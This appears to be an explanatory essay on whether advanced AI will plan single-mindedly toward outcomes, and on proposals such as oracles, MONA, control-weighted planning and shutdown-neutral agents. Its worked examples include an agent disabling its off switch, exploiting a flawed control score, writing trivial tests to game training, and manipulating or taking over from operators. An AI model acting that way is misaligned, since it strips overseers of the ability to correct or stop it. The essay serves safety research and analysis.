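Rivalry between AIs might favour those that care only about results. Byrnes grants that an AI which wants only paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. But he mainly expects a single AI to become dominant, and thinks it could do so without being a pure consequentialist. The mathematician John von Neumann wasn't one, and Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million sped-up, telepathic copies of von Neumann could stop any competitor from appearing. His argument is much weaker if several AIs compete for a long time.

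Preferences might also compete inside one mind, so that an AI reflecting on its values would gradually discard those that get in the way of results. Byrnes replies that an AI will optimize for whatever it wants, which can include these other preferences, so it needn't treat them as rules to obey grudgingly while looking for loopholes. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend will use all their intelligence to be one. A commenter objects that an AI averse to committing murder itself might still build a successor without that aversion, whereas one that wanted more people alive would want its successor to share that goal. Byrnes answers that some preferences about how events unfold do carry over. For example, an AI that wanted a certain person to stay in power continuously would want its successors to ensure this too. The objection therefore applies mainly to preferences about the AI's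 own conduct.

Byrnes is most worried by the argument from training. If training selects for high reward, it may in the limit select models that pursue only reward. He considers this a real danger for the brain-like AI he expects, because developers usually base rewards only on outward behaviour and its results. He believes human brains acquire compassion through a different kind of reward, and he is trying to work out how to build something similar, but he doesn't have a solution yet.

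### Personas and shaped cognition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected to this whole picture in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes the usual argument as saying that models train on many different tasks, power helps with most of them, and so the models learn to seek power in general. He thinks this assumes that a model has one narrow goal and pursues it "in a clean, consequentialist manner". Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the text they learn to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas, and it can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so that the model needn't work out the method from the goal.

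Amodei still takes the danger seriously. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without calculating that power would be useful.

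On LessWrong, one critic replied that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, well supported in economics, biology and computer security. The critic thought it no coincidence that current systems rarely seek power and also aren't very powerful. Kaj Sotala answered that an AI can recognise an incentive without acting on it. A consequentialist programming agent works out which actions would make it most likely that the software gets written, and identifies taking over the world as one option. An agent with what Sotala called shaped cognition does the sorts of things it has learned in training will produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world without being motivated by it. Sotala noted that human experts often see the right move at once, while novices struggle to reason it out, but also that reaching the Moon required reasoning about consequences.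 He didn't think his argument was strong enough to justify building a very capable AI.

The critic granted that developers might build AI this way for a while, but argued that even if they made a powerful system that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did, probably with less effort. Sotala had already described this as a different argument, about reckless people, and the distinction is fair. The critic's reply concerns which systems would win a contest, and it doesn't show that any particular system will become consequentialist. But it does mean that a safe design protects people only if it can compete or if others hold back.

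Another commenter suggested that whether AI becomes consequentialist depends on how long it waits to learn whether its actions worked. Predicting text gives feedback at every word and so favours imitation, while long delays favour planning. If so, Amodei's own forecast of AI that works alone for days or weeks on a single task is a reason for concern.

### Incoherent errors

The longer a task takes, however, the more chances a model has to lose its way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They gave each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

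error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. For example, suppose the model has to write a program that passes a certain test, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. If the program passes in 80 out of 100 runs, the error is 0.20, made up of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance, so error-incoherence is 80%. If it fails every time, error-incoherence is zero.

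The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. In all these settings, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, and that trend was noisy.

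Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are evidence against assuming that more capable models are automatically more single-minded. But their measure covers only a model's errors, so a model that nearly always succeeds can still have a very high score, as the example of the test shows. Their finding can therefore be consistent with Amodei's remark that models stay coherent for longer as they improve. More importantly, the researchers believe that their tasks rewarded what people wanted. They expect consistent error to dominate as models improve when training rewards the wrong thing, which is the case Yudkowsky and Byrnes worry about.

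### Proving theorems

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a shared prediction when discussing mathematics. Ngo thought an AI trained to prove theorems could far surpass humans without any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems to reach larger ones, and that even a very different kind of mathematician would need something to direct its search. But he accepted that whatever directs the search might not need to reflect on itself, and that a superhuman theorem prover without wider goals was plausible. He also expected skill at theorem proving to generalize more slowly than most other skills to taking over the world.

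AI has since become very good at mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. No AI takeover came before these advances, which fits both Ngo's suggestion and what Yudkowsky had conceded.

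These results aren't a clean test of the suggestion, because they come from general-purpose language models and Ngo had imagined a system trained on theorems. A correct proof also doesn't show what goals a system has, if any, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof regardless of the goals behind it. To learn about a model's goals, researchers would have to study how it searches for proofs, or how it acts when its task and surroundings change.

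Yudkowsky expected an AI that does science to be more dangerous than one that does mathematics. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means looking for a set-up whose results would distinguish between them, which is already a kind of planning. Ngo thought an AI could do this to varying degrees, and that analysing data from a particle collider is very different from controlling a body. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only studied data it had no part in collecting would be less dangerous than one that ran its own experiments, but he doubted that such a limited system could do enough to stop other people from building a more dangerous one.

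## Designs meant to avoid or limit consequentialist cognition

Several researchers have looked for ways to make AI useful without the pressures that come from planning toward outcomes. Some would have the AI only answer questions or imitate people. Others would give it shorter tasks, or let it plan freely but change its preferences.

### Answering and imitating

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky objects in the Arbital entry that many proposals for oracles have people ask for plans and then carry them out. Suppose someone asks an oracle for the plan most likely to complete the task in the shutdown example. The correct answer is plan B, which begins by disabling the off switch, and the oracle can give that answer without having a goal of its own. People can reject such a plan only if they understand it well enough to notice the problem. Oracles are therefore safest where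 people can check the answers without trusting the oracle, as they can with a mathematical proof.

Yudkowsky also suspects that the oracle's own reasoning could involve planning. To answer hard questions, the oracle might have to choose which thoughts to pursue based on where it expects them to lead.

An imitative AI copies what a particular human would do, rather than choosing actions by their results. Yudkowsky objects that if the human plans, an accurate imitation must represent planning internally. This is true, but representing a plan is different from wanting it to succeed. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide a body. A good imitation of a careful engineer would also include the engineer's reluctance to disable an off switch. A more practical problem is that a perfect imitation has no better judgement than the original, although it can run faster and in many copies. Developers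 who want better judgement have a reason to add training on results, and the system is then no longer only an imitator.

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more elaborate kind of oracle, the "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. It would give probabilities, and consider several competing theories when the data don't settle which is right. The objection to oracles applies here too, because a short program could repeatedly ask it which action would best serve some goal and carry out the answer. But Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail, which doesn't involve asking it for plans. The Scientist AI would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause serious harm, and the system would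 block the action if the probability were too high. The guardrail would have to withstand a planner that keeps proposing actions until one passes, since that process tends to select actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

### A planner for imaginary situations

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky granted that Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer than an agent, until someone described the real world to it. Soares added that even then some readers would see a difference, because the planner only describes plans while an agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that one line of code could turn the planner into an agent.

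He also worried that training an AI on imaginary problems might not produce one that cares only about imaginary problems, just as natural selection didn't produce animals that care only about reproducing. And an output that would harm the imaginary operators might also harm the real people who read it.

Ngo tried to narrow the proposal by suggesting that training might produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on how to manipulate the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Ngo also suggested letting the planner output only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but that a short plan that worked would be hard to find, and the danger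 would come from the search for it.

One advantage of Ngo's design is that a planner whose goals concern only an imaginary situation has no reason to interfere with its operators while it works. But people mostly want help with real problems, and the advantage shrinks as the imaginary situation becomes more like the real one.

### Short tasks and short horizons

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI needn't be a single agent. Companies develop AI to provide particular services, such as translation, and each service can have a bounded task and limited resources. Drexler thinks a large collection of services, including some that develop new ones, could do what people expect of a general superintelligence. If a service's task is to design a circuit and then stop, staying switched on does little to further that task.

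The hard part is connecting the services. Running a business, for example, requires planning across domains, because design decisions affect manufacturing, sales and law. People could do this planning, but they may slow everything down. Giving it to another AI would bring back the kind of planner the collection of services was supposed to replace. Drexler would leave the important decisions to people and have independent services propose plans and criticise each other's proposals. This would be safer, but competitors who let one AI run everything might move faster.

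Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a short horizon to training itself in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so it can reinforce an early step that sets up a way to cheat later. MONA gives each step credit only for the score it receives immediately. The overseer who provides the score can still look ahead and approve a step because it will probably be useful later. The AI can therefore learn long projects, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

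In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, but under MONA it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests earn 0.8 from the overseer, and the program then earns 0.5 on average by passing them. Trivial tests earn 0.4, but the program always passes and earns 1. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favors trivial tests, with a total of 1.4 against 1.3. MONA trains the test-writing step using only the overseer's scores for the tests, so it favors thorough ones.

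MONA also discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise, which is a serious drawback if people want AI to foresee more than they can. It doesn't prevent tricks that work within a single step, either. Training on short tasks may not guarantee short-range thinking. Yudkowsky told Ngo that limiting how much an AI can attend to at once was an obvious way to reduce danger, but that information about earlier events might still leak through whatever the AI could see.

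### A preference for human control

Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, sketches a paperclip maximizer that plans far ahead but lets people switch it off. It rates each plan by how well it fits two ideas, that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and that "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two ratings, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI that rated plans only by whether humans *ended up* in control could take power now and give it back much later.

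The shutdown example shows how this might work. Plan A was to carry on working, B was to disable the off switch, and C was to remove the risk of shutdown by a similar method. Suppose the agent now gives each plan a control score between 0 and 1, and adds half of it to the plan's chance of success:

total = chance of success + 0.5 × control score

| Plan | Chance of success | Control score | Total |
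|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on | 0.72 | 1 | 1.22 |
| B: disable the switch | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| C, with an accurate measure | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| C, with a flawed measure | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.245 |

With an accurate measure, the agent chooses A by a wide margin. The designers don't have to anticipate and forbid C, because it loses for the same reason as B. But if a flawed measure gives C a control score of 0.95, C beats A. A planner that compares many plans is especially likely to find such errors, since an inflated score gives a plan an advantage.

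Giving control more weight helps only up to a point. If C's control score is 0.95, the agent chooses A when the weight is above 1. If C's score is 0.99, the weight has to be above 5, and if it is 1, no weight is enough. A heavy weight also makes the agent too cautious. Suppose that in another task, a harmless plan succeeds 95% of the time but has a control score of 0.9 because the agent works for an hour without reporting back. The alternative succeeds 72% of the time and has a control score of 1. At any weight above 2.3, the agent chooses the worse plan to gain a trivial amount of control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers finding the right weight one of the two biggest problems for designs of this kind, along with the nearest unblocked strategy.

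Byrnes acknowledges that the AI's concept of control might fail in unfamiliar situations. He suggests that the AI could notice when things it normally associates with control no longer occur together, and then lower the plan's score or ask a person. He calls this a hard, open question. He is more confident that the AI wouldn't deliberately remove its own concern for control, because a plan to do so would score poorly on control, though it might still remove it by accident.

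A reader raised a different problem: whether people control an AI depends partly on what *would* happen if they wanted to switch it off. If the AI only prefers that pressing the switch be followed by shutdown, it might satisfy that preference by ensuring that nobody presses it. Byrnes replied that the AI could score whole courses of events and give lower scores to those in which it manipulates people. That seems right, but it requires the measure of control to recognise manipulation as well.

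### Indifference to the time of shutdown

Some designs don't require measuring control. Stuart Armstrong's "indifference" method compensates the agent for being shut down, so it expects the same utility either way. In the shutdown example, the compensation would be 0.80, the utility the agent could expect if it kept running. Plan A is then worth 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.80, and Plan B is still worth 0.78, so the agent leaves the switch alone. But Byrnes notes that such an agent wouldn't repair the switch if it broke.

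The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that agents should prefer one trajectory to another only when the two are equally long. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agent might prefer a short life with ten paperclips to a short life with five, but it would have no preference between any short life and any long one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

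This differs from valuing two options equally, because a tie disappears as soon as one option gets slightly better. Thornley gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but might pick at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Thornley's agents would keep choosing at random between lives of different lengths, however much one of them improved.

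Real plans usually leave the length of the agent's life uncertain. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent would then ignore how likely each length is. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state the rule for two plans, X and Y, that leave the same lengths possible. The agent chooses X if

Σ u(X | *l*) > Σ u(Y | *l*)

where u(X | *l*) is the utility it expects from X if its life has length *l*, and each sum covers all the possible lengths. In the shutdown example, suppose plan B leaves a tiny chance of early shutdown. If the agent runs to the end, A succeeds with probability 0.80 and B with probability 0.78. If someone shuts it down early, both fail. The agent therefore chooses A, however likely shutdown is. But this depends on B having a cost. If disabling the switch were free, the plans would tie, and if it also helped with the task,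 the agent would choose B.

To train agents this way, Cullen and colleagues have them repeat the same task and pay them less for choosing the same length again. In a game of collecting coins, the reward for a coin of value *c* is:

reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, *i* is the number of the current attempt, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of this length. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose a long life on its first two attempts. On the third, the best long life earns 0.9 and the best short one earns about 1.11. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

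A newer version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests whether two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, apply this training to an unfamiliar kind of choice. In 500 test questions, a model could raise its expected score overall by making a later shutdown more likely, but doing so lowered its score for each possible shutdown time. Before the training, Qwen chose this option with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Afterwards the figures were 0.30 and 0.23. This is encouraging, because the training questions involved no such gambles. But a neutral agent would never choose this option, and these were multiple-choice questions, not long tasks in which a model could resist shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every shutdown time, so it may have learned a cruder rule than intended.

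A neutral agent might also create other agents if they helped with its task. In a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that the agent's preferences don't rule this out, but replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long life and gets 100, while an agent that picks a length at random gets 50.5 on average. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares the agent only with others whose lives are equally long. They chose that measure deliberately, since always choosing the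 100 coins would require preferring the longer life, which is the preference they want to remove.

### The cost in usefulness

Thorstad suspects this sacrifice is unnecessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI that cared about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop. It could also take the request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous. Byrnes describes a known weakness in relying on what people want. An AI that aims for whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn those preferences, and then bring that future about. Thorstad's suggestion avoids this only if the AI also cares about respecting the request itself.

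In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky warns that some attempts to avoid consequentialism may face an unresolvable trade-off between safety and usefulness, though he doesn't call the research hopeless. How much usefulness people can give up depends on what they need the AI to do. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. He thought the first powerful AI would have to stop others from building dangerous ones, and he couldn't see how a weak system would do that. Ngo expected early systems to create wealth and advance science, and hoped they would also help with alignment research.

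Carlsmith also hopes to get that kind of help from AI of intermediate ability. His essay responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it pursued them hard enough. But he argues that a safe AI needs to follow instructions and reject actions such as resisting shutdown, and doesn't need long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue that hard. He compares this to a person who refuses to lie. Such a person may refuse to tell one lie now even if they will tell five later as a result, because they aren't trying to minimize the number of lies.

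Carlsmith thinks this kind of refusal can tolerate imperfect concepts. An AI with a slightly odd concept of cats may still recognise them in unfamiliar photographs, but the oddities matter much more if it tries to produce the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an AI whose concept of honesty differs a little from ours might still reject the same dangerous plans.

He concedes that people will want some AI to pursue results over years, such as making money for a client, and that this gives it a reason to seek power. If it has many ways to take over, it may find one that its principles don't rule out, even if those principles match human ones perfectly. He therefore wants developers to limit what an AI can do as well as what it wants. If an AI has only a few routes to power, all of them risky, it may decide that none is worth trying. He adds that a goal lasting several years is very different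 from one covering the whole future, and that AI with much shorter goals could still do useful work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour.

Carlsmith suggests that an AI could use its principles as a filter instead of trying to maximize them. In the re-scored example, the agent could reject every plan with a control score below 0.97 and then choose the remaining plan most likely to succeed. It would reject C, which scores 0.95, and choose A. But if the flawed measure gave C a score of 0.98, C would pass the filter and the agent would choose it. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AI with poorly understood motives to turn down power. If people have to do so, he wants them to use the early systems to find a better approach quickly.
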